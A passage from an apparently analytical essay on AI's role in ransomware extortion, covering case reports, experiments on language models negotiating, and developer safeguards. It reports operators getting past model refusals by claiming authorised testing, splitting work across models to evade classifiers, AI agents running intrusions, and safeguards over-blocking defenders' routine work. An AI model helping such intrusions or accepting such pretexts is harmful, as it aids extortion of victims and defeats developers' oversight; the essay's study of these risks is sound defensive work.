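AI seems to have done the most in JadePuffer, which the security firm Sysdig describes as the first ransomware attack run by an AI agent. According to CNN Indonesia's *Minim Tangan Manusia, Ransomware AI Bisa Serang Korban Sendiri* (2026), hackers prepared the attack, but it then ran without human intervention. The hackers may have set the ransom in advance or left it to the agent. Either way, an agent that carries out the attack by itself is a large advance in hacking, but it would be an advance in pricing only if the agent also studied the victim and chose the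 sum.

### 8,257 messages to AI models

The strongest evidence comes from criminals who failed to protect their own servers. Investigators usually have to infer what criminals ask of AI, but they could read the conversations stored on these servers. SOCRadar's *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware* (2026), published in October, describes an AI-driven operation run by affiliates of those two ransomware groups. *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that SOCRadar found seven exposed servers, which held conversations with AI models, stolen passwords and 46 builds of encryption software.

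The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes a directory that recorded 8,257 messages in 133 sessions. The operators targeted an estimated 62 organisations. SOCRadar believes that they speak Russian, and that they supply infrastructure to partners in several groups as well as breaking into companies and extorting them with stolen data.

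This operation was less automated than the PaperCut campaign. A person wrote instructions for a particular victim and reviewed every step, while commercial AI models carried out the intrusion through a coding agent. When a model refused, the operator usually stayed with that model and described the request as authorised security testing. AI also kept the operation's notes on victims, stolen passwords and progress. The operation averaged two sessions per targeted organisation. If a person must approve each step, that person's time limits the number of victims.

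The published totals count messages and sessions, so they don't show what percentage of requests served each stage. According to SOCRadar, after getting in, the operators usually mapped the network, tried to gain administrator control, collected passwords, and then copied out files, giving priority to those from finance, human resources, legal departments and executives.

Almost all of this is intrusion. Only the choice of files resembles monetisation, since those departments' documents are the most useful for setting a price or making a threat. But a folder's name often shows which department it belongs to, so a model can choose files this way without reading them, let alone estimating what the victim would pay to keep them private.

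AI does not account for everything the operators achieved. SOCRadar calls password reuse the main force multiplier. In one case, a single reused password opened a victim's remote access, servers, backups and security management. The operators' own logs show mixed results against the security software that large companies use. A gang with the same password and no AI would also have found the break-in easy, though it might have needed more people to attack as many organisations.

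The archive could also miss some uses of AI, because its messages come from a coding agent, a tool for running commands on computers. Someone who wanted help with a letter to a victim could more easily have used an ordinary chatbot, and a group's negotiator might work on another machine. The archive is therefore much better evidence that affiliates used AI to hack than that they didn't use it to bargain.

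### What The Gentlemen's leaders wanted from AI

Ransom-ISAC's *The Gentlemen Ransomware Group* (2026) analyses 3,366 leaked messages from November 2025 to April 2026, most of them by the group's administrator and a few close partners. In one, the administrator recommends having GPT and Claude play the negotiator and write the messages. The group's members communicate in Russian and use a translation website for English, so a model could save them from hiring a fluent English speaker.

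They also used AI for technical work. Check Point Research reports that the administrator built a control panel in three days with AI-written code and told affiliates to look up firewall details with AI instead of asking colleagues. One affiliate complained that the AI's advice was useless. Ransom-ISAC found no sign in the chats that AI had exploited flaws automatically or moved through a victim's network.

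Six months later, SOCRadar found affiliates of the same group routinely doing the latter. The practice may have spread quickly, or the affiliates on the exposed servers may never have taken part in the leaked conversations. Ransom-ISAC could identify only 66 victims in the chats, about 16% of those the group had publicly claimed, and many channels are missing from the leak.

Members of The Gentlemen discussed using AI to read stolen data but probably never did it. One of them suggested renting powerful processors to run a model without safety restrictions. Ransom-ISAC lists the processors as rented in its timeline but elsewhere treats the idea as a proposal. Check Point Research thinks nobody carried it out, since the member who suggested it admitted to having no idea how. According to KELA's *Inside The Gentlemen Leak* (2026), the model was meant to go through hundreds of gigabytes of victims'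 files and work out routes to further systems, so the plan was partly for hacking.

People set the prices, and they did so rather crudely. Ransom-ISAC describes a standard price list:

| Item | Opening price |
|---|---|
| Decryption | $65,000 to $80,000 |
| Removal of stolen data | $95,000 to $120,000 |
| Report on the victim's security weaknesses | $25,000 |
| Everything together | $100,000 to $225,000 |

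This is a form of menu pricing, and it takes little account of the victim's size. In one negotiation, the group opened at $225,000, or 0.14% of the victim's revenue, which it knew to be $163 million. The larger companies in Hack and Wu's records actually paid a median of 0.22%. The group may have asked for less than it could have got, and using a model to compare the victim with similar companies might have revealed this.

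The rest of that negotiation makes a higher opening demand look less promising. The victim offered $15,000 and argued that its country prohibited ransom payments. The gang's last demand was $190,000. One victim in the same leak apparently paid that amount, so this may be the case that Check Point Research described. If so, the gang learned by refusing to give in that the victim would pay more than twelve times what it had offered.

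The group also judged by hand how much pressure a victim would feel. KELA cites a member who said that a utility with $20 million in revenue could be a better target than a manufacturer with $200 million, because an outage would hurt the utility more. Making such judgements requires some knowledge of business, but not searching through the victim's files.

In one case the gang's members did read stolen files closely. Check Point Research describes how they found a record of a British software consultancy's work for a Turkish company among documents stolen from the consultancy, and used it in an attack on the Turkish company. They then planned to offer that company proof that its supplier had exposed it, so that it could sue, and drafted a letter warning the consultancy of penalties under data protection law. AI could do this kind of cross-referencing across every archive a gang holds. But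 both companies ended up on the leak site, so the reading probably gave the gang another victim without earning it a ransom from either.

### Tools that gangs advertise

A gang called TITAN makes the most direct claim to use AI for pricing. *ИИ-вымогатели* (Samusenko, 2026) reports the gang's claims, citing researchers at Positive Technologies, a Russian security company. TITAN says its tool ranks stolen documents by confidentiality, finds those that would most damage the victim's reputation, and looks for signs of tax evasion. It says the tool then uses these findings to calculate the largest ransom the victim can certainly pay. It also says the tool runs on the gang's own servers and processes up to 700 gigabytes in under an hour.

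If the tool works as described, it is close to what the pricing view predicts. But its speed is hard to believe if a language model reads everything. Even if only 1% of the 700 gigabytes were text, the model would have to read more than a billion words in an hour. More plausibly, the tool sorts most files by name, type or keyword and gives a model only a small selection to read. That could still help extortionists, since a few documents may be enough to set a price.

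The advertised calculation also concerns what a victim can afford, not what it would pay to keep its files private. The search for damaging files could help with that, but TITAN's claims include no evidence that victims paid more.

Gangs have reasons to exaggerate what such tools can do. They compete for affiliates, who choose between groups partly by the services offered, and victims may be more frightened if they believe the gang has already found their worst secrets. Companies that sell protection also have reasons to repeat the claims. In the same article, an analyst at Positive Technologies recommends the company's product for classifying sensitive data.

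In 2025, GLOBAL GROUP, another ransomware operation, advertised a chatbot for negotiating with victims. McArdle later said that some gangs let chatbots handle the opening stages of negotiation, which suggests that the idea is now in use. These stages are fairly routine, though, so the gangs may gain little beyond savings on wages.

Samusenko also quotes Irina Mezheneva, an analyst at the Russian company Gazinformservice, who thinks AI helps mainly with low-skill tasks, such as writing convincing phishing emails and sorting stolen files. She says hacking into a network and staying there is still complex engineering that AI has not radically simplified. SOCRadar's findings, published two weeks later, partly contradict her view. They show models doing much of that engineering, although a person still directed the work.

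### Threats that reached victims

*Ransomware's new AI tactic could inflate cyber claims* (Snape, 2026) reports that Kennedys, a law firm that advises victims, has seen established gangs use AI in bargaining. The gangs send victims AI-written analyses of the legal trouble they could face, listing the data the gang says it has stolen and the penalties and other liabilities that might follow. In July 2026 the firm's lawyers said they had begun seeing these analyses only in the previous couple of months, and that the tactic was not yet widespread.

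This is better evidence than an advertisement because the reports reached real victims, but it doesn't show that a model had read the files. Arran Roberts, a partner at Kennedys, said that nobody knows how the gangs produce the reports or whether they have the documents they mention. A model could write an alarming analysis from general assumptions about what data such a company keeps. One report cited the maximum penalties without accounting for the type of data involved or what a regulator would count in the victim's favour.

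Such a report may work best on the first day, when the victim doesn't yet know what the gang took. It may also help the victim. Alexandra O'Hare, another lawyer at the firm, pointed out that investigators can use references to particular folders to see where to look. If gangs send exaggerated reports to everyone, lawyers will learn to discount even the accurate ones.

Kennedys doesn't estimate whether victims who received these analyses paid more often or paid larger sums. That would be the most useful thing to know, and a law firm with enough cases could estimate it by comparing these victims with similar ones who received an ordinary threat.

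### What investigators can and can't see

The table sorts the cases by the stage at which AI helped. "Unknown" means that the evidence described above doesn't settle the matter.

| Case | Intrusion | Reading stolen data | Setting the demand | Bargaining | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Wrote the ransom notes | AI company's records |
| Aur0ra | Yes | Searched for passwords | Unknown | Unknown | Files from the gang's AI tool |
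| 3AM | Probably | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Behaviour on the network |
| JadePuffer | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Security firm's investigation |
| INC and The Gentlemen affiliates | Yes | Possibly helped choose files | Unknown | Unknown | Exposed servers |
| The Gentlemen's leaders | Coding and look-ups | Discussed | No sign of it | Wrote messages | Leaked chats |
| TITAN | No known claim | Claimed | Claimed | No known claim | Gang's own claims |
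| GLOBAL GROUP | No known claim | No known claim | No known claim | Claimed | Advertisement |
| Kennedys' clients | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Legal threats | Lawyers' observations |

Investigators have good evidence of AI helping with break-ins or work inside networks in several cases, but of AI setting a demand in only one. This comparison is misleading because the people who publish such cases are mostly security firms, whose sensors are on victims' networks and are more likely to detect hacking than how a demand was set.

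An AI agent that tries passwords or searches for backups leaves records on the victim's machines. If a gang instead copies the files and has a model read them on its own computer, the victim has no record of the model's work and sees only the amount demanded. Bargaining leaves partial evidence, because the victim sees every message but can't easily tell whether a model, a translator or a fluent criminal wrote it.

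Differences in detection rates could heavily skew the number of documented cases. If gangs used AI equally often for intrusion and for pricing, but investigators noticed one intrusion use in five and one pricing use in fifty, they would find ten intrusion cases for every pricing case. Nobody knows the real detection rates, so the case counts are very weak evidence of how often criminals use AI for each purpose.

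AI use is hard to confirm even in intrusions. In the year to the end of June 2026, Sophos marked 86 cases from the service that monitors its customers' networks as involving AI. After individual review, it confirmed only 34 as attackers using AI, and its analysts found another four by other means. Sophos had to discard most of its suspected cases even though it could examine the victims' machines, so a company like it has little hope of recognising when a price came from a model.

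AI companies can see more, because a criminal who uses their models for pricing leaves a record with them. But criminals may be choosing different models for different tasks. Aur0ra used commercial models for hacking, as did the affiliates that SOCRadar exposed. The Gentlemen considered running a model on rented processors to read stolen data, and TITAN says it uses its own servers for this. If this is typical, AI companies will also see more of the hacking than of the reading. Anthropic could describe all of GTG-2002's work because that criminal used Claude for everything.

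The documented cases also overrepresent careless criminals. Investigators learned about Aur0ra's agents and the 8,257 messages because someone left servers exposed. More careful gangs may use AI more effectively at any stage, or may need it less.

Leaked internal chats are less affected by this bias, because gang members have no reason to hide from each other how they set a price. The chats of The Gentlemen and the Silent Ransom Group cover both intrusion and negotiation, and analysts have so far reported no case in either leak where AI set the demand. That counts against the idea that AI pricing is already common but hidden. However, both leaks are incomplete, and the one from The Gentlemen ends in April 2026, before TITAN's claims and the legal analyses that Kennedys describes.

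## Whether language models can value a victim and bargain well

Records of real extortion rarely show the most a victim would have paid, but in an experiment researchers can set each side's limit and measure how much of the available money a negotiator wins. No published experiment appears to have tested language models bargaining over a ransom. The closest ones involve property sales, job offers, second-hand goods and overdue loans, and each differs from extortion in ways that could overstate or understate how well models would do at it.

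### Bargaining against people

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had MBA students at an elite American business school negotiate with GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, at the end of a negotiation course. In one exercise, the students played the seller of a property and GPT-5 played the buyer, and they negotiated only the price. Each side knew its own limit, the price at which it would do better to walk away, but not the other side's. Over 68 sessions, GPT-5 won 60.3% of the gap between the two limits and the students won 39.7%.

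Suppose a ransomware victim would pay up to $600,000 and the gang would accept almost anything. A negotiator who wins half the difference between those amounts collects about $300,000, and one who wins 60.3% collects about $362,000, or 21% more. That gain disappears if the harder bargaining drives away more than 17% of the victims who would otherwise have paid.

The 60.3% may overstate GPT-5's skill. The model was always the buyer, and no pair of humans did the same exercise for comparison, so part of its advantage could come from the role. In 40 sessions about a job offer with several terms, the students won 53.8% and GPT-5 won 46.2%, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhu, Cui and colleagues cite research finding that trained students do about as well as professional negotiators. But a professional who represents ransomware victims may know what the same gang accepted in earlier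 cases, and the students had no such information about GPT-5.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Manning and colleagues, 2025) compared 216 people with several leading language models in trading games. The two groups earned similar amounts, though the models made more cautious offers and conceded more. Conventional statistical programs written for the game earned the most, although other players often refused their aggressive offers. If that holds for ransoms, a gang could get a better pricing strategy from ordinary software and would need a language model mainly to hold the conversation.

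### Collecting from people who don't want to pay

Buyers and sellers usually both want a deal, but a ransomware victim would rather not deal with the gang at all. Debt collection is closer to extortion in this respect. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese lender that used both people and AI to phone borrowers who had missed a payment.

Each month the lender took a random 10% of newly overdue debts above 300 yuan (about $42). Until the fifth day, AI called half of these borrowers and people called the other half. People then took over all the cases. By day five, AI had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue money than people had. The gap shrank to 0.8 points by day 30 but barely narrowed over the next 11 months. Borrowers whom AI had called first were also more likely to miss later payments.

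The AI dates from about 2021, before today's language models, so its clumsiness on the phone is weak evidence of what a gang could use now. However, borrowers also made fewer promises to the AI and broke more of the ones they made, and Choi and colleagues suspect this was partly because people feel less obliged to a machine. In an earlier experiment they cite, an AI caller sold loan renewals as well as proficient staff did, but its success rate fell by 80% when it began by saying it was an AI.

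This weakness should matter less in extortion. Few victims feel a duty to pay a thief, and in a written chat they may not know they are dealing with a machine. The debt collection results therefore probably understate how well a current model would negotiate a ransom.

*Everyone is unique* (2026) tests whether newer models can adapt to the individual debtor. Its simulated debtors differ in personality as well as finances, and most existing models succeeded in fewer than 75% of cases. A rate close to that would be very good for a gang, but these debtors legally owed the money and faced consequences if they didn't pay. Because they were simulated, the test is also weak evidence of how much a personal message would sway a real finance director.

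### Warm agents, ruthless agents and better models

In the largest negotiation experiment, *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for AI negotiators. Every negotiator then bargained with every other over a chair, a tenancy and a job, in a tournament of about 120,000 negotiations according to the paper's first version. All the negotiators ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the tournament compares instructions rather than models.

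Agents told to be warm reached more deals but won less per deal. Dominant agents won more when they reached a deal, but were no more likely to reach one. For a gang, that would mean choosing between a higher payment rate and a higher average settlement. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports on a later version with over 180,000 negotiations. It describes an agent designed to win by ruthless tactics, which struggled to win much money because its opponents often walked away.

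Ruthlessness may be more profitable in extortion than in ordinary sales, because a buyer can leave a rude seller and buy from someone else, but a law firm that refuses to pay may see its clients' files published. The Silent Ransom Group mocked a victim's offer and, according to its own records, still collected $6 million. But many victims of data theft do refuse to pay, and harsh treatment may lead some undecided victims to refuse too.

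Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) found that the choice of model affected prices more than instructions to bargain aggressively. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees let Claude buy and sell their belongings for them, with a budget of $100 each. The agents negotiated in four parallel markets. In two, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model, and in the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Haiku 4.5 instead. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did, about 13% of the average price of $20.05. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave them.

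People with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage and rated their deals as fair as people with the stronger model did. A gang with a poor chatbot might likewise settle for too little for months without realising it, since it never learns what its victims would have paid.

A newer or larger model isn't always a better bargainer. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had models haggle over real products. GPT-4o-mini made the most profit per sale but closed so few sales that GPT-4.1 earned more in total. Within the Qwen family, larger models got better prices. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found a similar pattern among Google's Gemini models but not across all the models it tested.

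Fluent writing may do little to help a model negotiate a better price. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) limited agents in a simulated supply chain to exchanging numbers, with no written messages. They still reached agreement 96.4% of the time and divided the gains much as they did with messages. But these agents were bargaining over contracts with a definite value. A ransomware victim also has to decide whether to believe the gang, and the gang can't persuade the victim with numbers alone.

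### Estimating what the other side would pay

The pricing view depends on models judging a victim's limit well, and these experiments test that ability only indirectly. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), buyers and sellers kept their limits secret. Leading models closed 86% to 98% of deals, but how the gains were split varied by up to 50 percentage points between models. A gang that replaced a competent negotiator with a badly chosen model could therefore lose far more than GPT-5 gained against the students.

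In about half of the property sessions in *PieArena*, GPT-5 had extra software that tracked what the other side seemed to want and planned each round. GPT-5 got a larger share of the money with the software, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment had only 68 sessions, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. In negotiations between models over several terms, the same software helped weaker models a lot and the leading ones much less.

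GPT-5 had to infer the students' limits from what they wrote, but an extortionist's model could also read the victim's files. The tests on Enron's emails showed that models can find secrets, but none of these experiments gave a model a company's documents and asked it to estimate the most that company would pay.

A mistake in *Project Deal* illustrates the difference. After interviewing an employee for less than ten minutes, Claude bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Claude had judged his taste correctly, but most people would pay much less for a second identical snowboard. A model reading stolen files could similarly pick out a damaging document without knowing that the company had already reported the matter to its regulator, which would make the threat to publish it much less valuable.

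### Threats, lies and promises

In the experiment closest to extortion, models receive threats instead of making them. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) wrote 101 scenarios for *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* in which somebody threatens a person or business. In one, a dishonest company tells a restaurant owner to buy an advertising listing or it will spread damaging rumours. The model can only give in or refuse, so it can't haggle over the sum.

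In preliminary trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in. Others gave in even to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas unless the target dropped a campaign. Strong models often gave in to these as readily as to real threats. The researchers then rewrote the instructions to get more sensible behaviour, because they were testing a way to divert threats, not measuring how easily models give in. The experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so newer models may behave differently. Still, a victim that let an untested model decide whether to pay would be taking a serious risk.

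None of the lawful tests includes a victim's doubt about whether the gang will keep its word. In *Project Deal*, the employees met and handed over their goods. A victim paying for silence gets only a promise, so even a negotiator skilful enough to get most of what the victim would pay may not get much.

Lying gave the agents in *PieArena* a small advantage. According to the paper's statistical model, in matches between language models, an agent that lied throughout against an honest opponent would win about 3 percentage points more of the money than if both had been equally honest. A gang risks more by lying than these agents did, because it deals with the same negotiation firms repeatedly and its chats may leak.

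### Cheaper negotiations, and more of them

A gang could use AI bargaining to win larger settlements, to win the same settlements with fewer paid negotiators, or to bargain with far more victims at once and in more languages. The evidence that AI can win larger settlements against skilled people comes mainly from GPT-5's property sessions. There is broader evidence that models can roughly match people, so a gang is more likely to save on labour than to win larger settlements.

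Those savings matter mostly when ransoms are small. Suppose a model saves a gang $3,000 in a negotiator's wages per paying victim. If the average settlement is $400,000, the gang loses money if the model settles for even 1% less than a person would. If the average settlement is $20,000, the model can settle for up to 15% less before the gang is worse off. Choi and colleagues found a similar pattern in debt collection, where AI was less cost-effective than people even after subtracting the callers' wages, except on smaller debts, where it was about equal.

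Businesses already use AI to negotiate in bulk. In 2022 Walmart adopted software from Pactum to renegotiate supplier contracts that, according to Vaccaro and colleagues, staff could not feasibly have handled individually. The overall winner of their tournament prepared systematically before each of nearly 400 negotiations, which a person could hardly do. Negotiating in bulk would be most useful to extortionists after a mass break-in like the PaperCut campaign, provided that the victims reply.

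Bargaining in many languages is harder than translating. *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (2026) ran the same 12 buying and renting scenarios in English and Korean. The agents reached agreement 52.5% of the time in English and 77.3% in Korean. The rate was higher in Korean in every scenario except one, where all the negotiations succeeded in both languages. A gang could easily get a chatbot to bargain in Korean but couldn't assume the chatbot would bargain as it does in English. The chatbot might reach more agreements in Korean simply because it gives larger discounts.

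### When the victim has a model too

Victims, insurers and professional negotiators can use the same models as extortionists. In *Project Deal*, an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer for the same item, a saving almost as large as an Opus seller's gain. If both sides improved their models equally, the two effects would nearly cancel out.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues found that the seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. Changing the seller's model moved the average discount by 14.9 percentage points when the weakest model was buying, compared with only 2.6 points for changing the buyer's model when the weakest was selling. This advantage may not carry over to gangs, even though an extortionist resembles a seller. In the experiment, both sides knew the product's retail price and only the seller knew its wholesale cost. A ransom has no retail price, and the victim knows much more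 than the gang about what paying is worth.

Victims can also use a model more safely than gangs can. A gang that wants to save on negotiators has to let its chatbot read and answer whatever victims write. A victim has only one negotiation, so it can keep a person in the chat and use the model privately for advice. Models can be easy to trick. One of the agents that won the most money in Vaccaro and colleagues' tournament got opposing agents to reveal their private bargaining positions. A victim could similarly get a gang's chatbot to reveal the lowest sum it was allowed to accept.

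In IT Brew's *ransomware actors pitch automated chatbots* (2025), a professional negotiator named North thinks a victim might be able to get a poorly trained chatbot to ignore its instructions. North also expects a chatbot not to respond to the emotional appeals that negotiators make to human criminals, such as pleading that the victim is a small family firm.

However, an older experiment in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) found that a model could improve its result against GPT-4 by 20% by pretending to be desperate. Newer models may be harder to fool, and one that had read the victim's financial accounts could check whether the victim really couldn't pay. But the human gangs in Hack and Wu's records also gave in to such claims, so a chatbot that did the same might be no worse than the people it replaced.

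A gang can limit these risks by having a person check what the chatbot agrees to, though the chatbot saves less labour the more that person intervenes. According to Axios' *Ransomware gangs experiment with AI* (2025), people at GLOBAL GROUP can review its chatbot's messages and set the victims' deadlines.

Victims might pay more if they tell their AI negotiator how much they can spend, such as the full limit of an insurance policy. In Zhu, Sun and colleagues' experiment, buyers' agents with large budgets gave in sooner and got smaller discounts, although their instructions were to get the lowest possible price. Some agents went over their budgets.

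Evidence from real ransomware cases is thin. LLRX's *Changing the Game* (2025) proposes that organisations use algorithms to simulate negotiations, and Flare's *Prepare for Ransomware Negotiations* describes a simulator for practising ransom chats. Neither shows that victims pay less as a result. Moty Cristal, a negotiator at the security firm Sygnia, warns in eSecurity Planet's *Don’t Respond to Ransomware Attackers With AI, Experts Say* that AI misses human emotion and could make a confrontation worse. His warning is a reason not to let a model write the replies, but it matters less if the model only estimates what the gang will accept.

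Large companies can already hire negotiators who know the gangs, so a model may add little for them. Small firms without such help have more to gain, and a gang would also save the most, relative to the ransom, by using a chatbot to negotiate with them. Models might help small firms more by assessing the damage than by haggling. If models let more victims work out for themselves what a gang has taken, as many of CL0P's MOVEit victims could, some would find they had no reason to negotiate.

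## What the answer means for safeguards against misuse

A company and the gang that stole its files could ask a language model much the same question about which files would hurt the company most. AI developers can block all requests to write ransomware, but blocking requests to read financial accounts or advise on negotiations would turn away many of their ordinary customers.

If AI mainly helps extortionists break into more organisations, safeguards against hacking deal with most of the problem. If it mainly helps them understand victims and set ransoms, much of the harm comes from requests that look like office work, such as summarising accounts or ranking documents. If victims' reasons to pay limit what gangs can earn, safeguards against either use won't reduce their income much, and backups or limits on ransom payments may do more.

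Safeguards against hacking are useful in all three cases, because victims lose far more than criminals gain. In their model of ransomware attacks on small firms, Murray and colleagues assume that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000, so gangs collect an average of about $165,000 per completed attack. They put the cost of recovery at $650,000. About 80% of the loss therefore never reaches the gang. If AI doubled break-ins without raising gangs' revenue, it would still do a great deal of damage.

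### Anthropic's safeguards

After discovering GTG-2002, the extortionist who relied on Claude Code, Anthropic banned the accounts and began developing a classifier (a program that sorts AI traffic into acceptable and suspicious) for this kind of activity. It also developed a second detection method for its routine enforcement and gave technical details to its partners.

The bans came after the attacks, and a criminal who loses one account can try to open another or switch to a different company's model. The classifier is more promising than bans because it could catch the next extortionist earlier. GTG-2002 used Claude for both hacking and pricing, so a classifier that detected either could have exposed the whole operation.

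Anthropic's more recent safeguards concentrate on hacking. It released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a system that hands riskier requests about cybersecurity and a few other subjects to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic gave a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers Claude Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted. SC Media describes a two-stage check. The first stage looks for signs of misuse in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a request. A classifier then makes the final decision on whatever the first stage flags.

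Anthropic has published a detailed list of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should and shouldn't block. The table gives the examples most relevant to extortion.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, hiding from security software, copying stolen data out of a network | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, attacking passwords, gaining wider control of a network | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
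| Low-risk dual use | Identifying people and systems from open sources, research on the dark web | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Fixing known flaws, analysing logs, responding to an incident | Allow |
| Out of scope | Scams without malware, general financial crime | Leave to other classifiers, or allow |

Most steps of an intrusion fall into the top two rows. Anthropic's examples across all the rows don't include reading files that a gang has already copied, setting a demand or negotiating, and researching people from public sources counts as low-risk. Anthropic says that separate classifiers block some out-of-scope activities and that it doesn't consider others harmful, but it doesn't specify which are which. The classifier it began developing in 2025 may also catch some monetisation.

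Handing requests to a weaker model works better against hacking than against pricing. For Fable 5, the weaker model is Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic calls "generally much less capable than Mythos Preview" at cybersecurity, according to CyberScoop. A hacker would therefore get less help, though CyberScoop considers Opus 4.8's abilities impressive too. An extortionist who wants to search stolen emails would get almost as much help as before, because models from 2024 and early 2025 could already find secrets in Enron's emails. To prevent that use, a developer would have to refuse the request altogether.

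### What thresholds and tests measure

AI companies' safety frameworks typically rely on what Murray and colleagues call "if-then scenarios", in which a company adds specified safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a certain level of dangerous ability. Murray and colleagues object that these thresholds measure ability instead of harm, so nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce harm. Extortion adds a further difficulty, because a new model could be no better at hacking than its predecessor but much better at working out what a victim would pay, and a threshold for hacking ability would not detect that change.

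Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get past its safeguards, has the same limitation. It has five levels, from 0 to 4, based on how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many offensive tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into a working attack, and how easily criminals could find it.

The comparison with existing tools measures uplift. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. But Anthropic defines this uplift as a gain in hacking ability, so a jailbreak that only helped a gang set better prices could also rate zero, however much money it brought in. Anthropic could still use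 its discretion to raise the rating.

Murray and colleagues' risk model treats payment separately from hacking, with one estimate for the chance that a victim pays and another for the size of the ransom. The team had difficulty finding a test of AI's abilities to link to these estimates. They considered 24 sets of cybersecurity tests and chose two: Cybench, a collection of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses flaws from real software. Neither measures negotiation. The team linked both payment estimates to Cybench because its cryptography puzzles give some indication of how well a gang could encrypt files, but conceded that the size of the ransom probably has little to do with either test.

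The table shows some of the estimates for ransomware attacks on small firms. The figures in the first column come from published data and expert review, and the rest come from a language model playing five kinds of security expert. Each figure is an estimate of the most likely value.

| | Little or no AI | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves the hardest test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups making such attacks | 10 | 12 | 18 |
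| Attempts per group each year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of getting in | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Chance that the victim pays | 30% | 34% | 30% |
| Average payment | $550,000 | $627,000 | $625,000 |

Between the first column and the last, the product of the top three rows rises about 2.8-fold, while the product of the bottom two rises 13%. These figures are approximate because most likely values don't combine exactly. The estimates support the intrusion view, but the method made that outcome likely because the simulated experts learned which hacking tasks an AI system could solve and nothing about how well it could read a company's files or bargain.

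Nine human experts also made estimates for this scenario. They expected AI to cause a much larger increase in total harm than the simulated experts did. One of their biggest disagreements was over whether AI would persuade more victims to pay. Some thought AI could find more valuable material to threaten victims with and write more persuasively for gangs whose first language isn't English. Others replied that company policy often decides whether a victim pays, that professional negotiators would outclass the AI, and that a very large demand may simply put a small firm out of business.

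In older AI models, most abilities improved together, so a model that was good at programming was usually good at negotiating too. Developers now train models more heavily on technical tasks with clear right answers, which may have weakened the connection between hacking and negotiating skill. If so, a developer can't use hacking tests to estimate how much its model would help a gang bargain, and would have to test bargaining directly.

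### When extortion looks like office work

An extortionist could make nearly the same requests of a model as people doing legitimate work. An accountant preparing a company for sale may give a model thousands of the company's documents and ask what the business is worth and what could damage it. A lawyer whose client's data was stolen may ask which files create the greatest legal risk. A victim's negotiator may ask how low the other side is likely to go.

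Extortionists are so rare among these users that even an accurate classifier would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose that 100 of 10 million conversations with a model about company documents belong to extortionists. A classifier that catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest would find 90 criminal conversations and raise about 100,000 false alarms, so fewer than one in a thousand flagged conversations would be criminal.

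Looking at a whole session instead of a single request could help a lot. A request to add up an organisation's salaries is innocent by itself. In Anthropic's reconstruction of GTG-2002's sessions, the model's running summary also contained a list of abandoned targets, a plan to make money from the access, and an instruction to move on to the next victim when finished. If this kind of context cut the false alarm rate in the example to one in 100,000 conversations, there would be only about 100 false alarms, and nearly half of the flagged conversations would be criminal.

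But a gang can hide the context by hacking with one company's model and reading the files with another's. It can also lie about having permission to test a network, as GTG-2002 did. Anthropic acknowledges that for much security work, only the user's identity and authorisation separate legitimate use from harmful use, which is why it wants to limit riskier requests to users it knows.

Developers could in principle verify law firms and ransom negotiators in the same way. This would help victims' advisers, but it wouldn't stop a corrupt one, such as the DigitalMint negotiator who secretly worked with hackers. It would also be impractical for accountants, who far outnumber security testers and rarely expect to need permission to analyse a balance sheet.

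False alarms from Fable 5's safeguards affect defenders. According to CSO, Anthropic says the model hands over a request in under 5% of sessions, but that average is a poor guide to how often this happens to people who work in security. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that in early testing the model handed over routine tasks in incident response and basic forensics. Anthropic itself lists incident response as benign. The company admitted at launch that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and said it aimed to reduce false positives. Similar safeguards on reading documents and negotiating would affect victims when they had the least time to appeal, since some gangs set a new deadline every day.

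Carlini and colleagues suggest that developers monitor their traffic for users with criminal aims and new kinds of attack, provided they protect ordinary users' privacy. Examining whole sessions makes this privacy harder to protect, because the conversations that most resemble extortion contain other companies' confidential accounts and legal advice.

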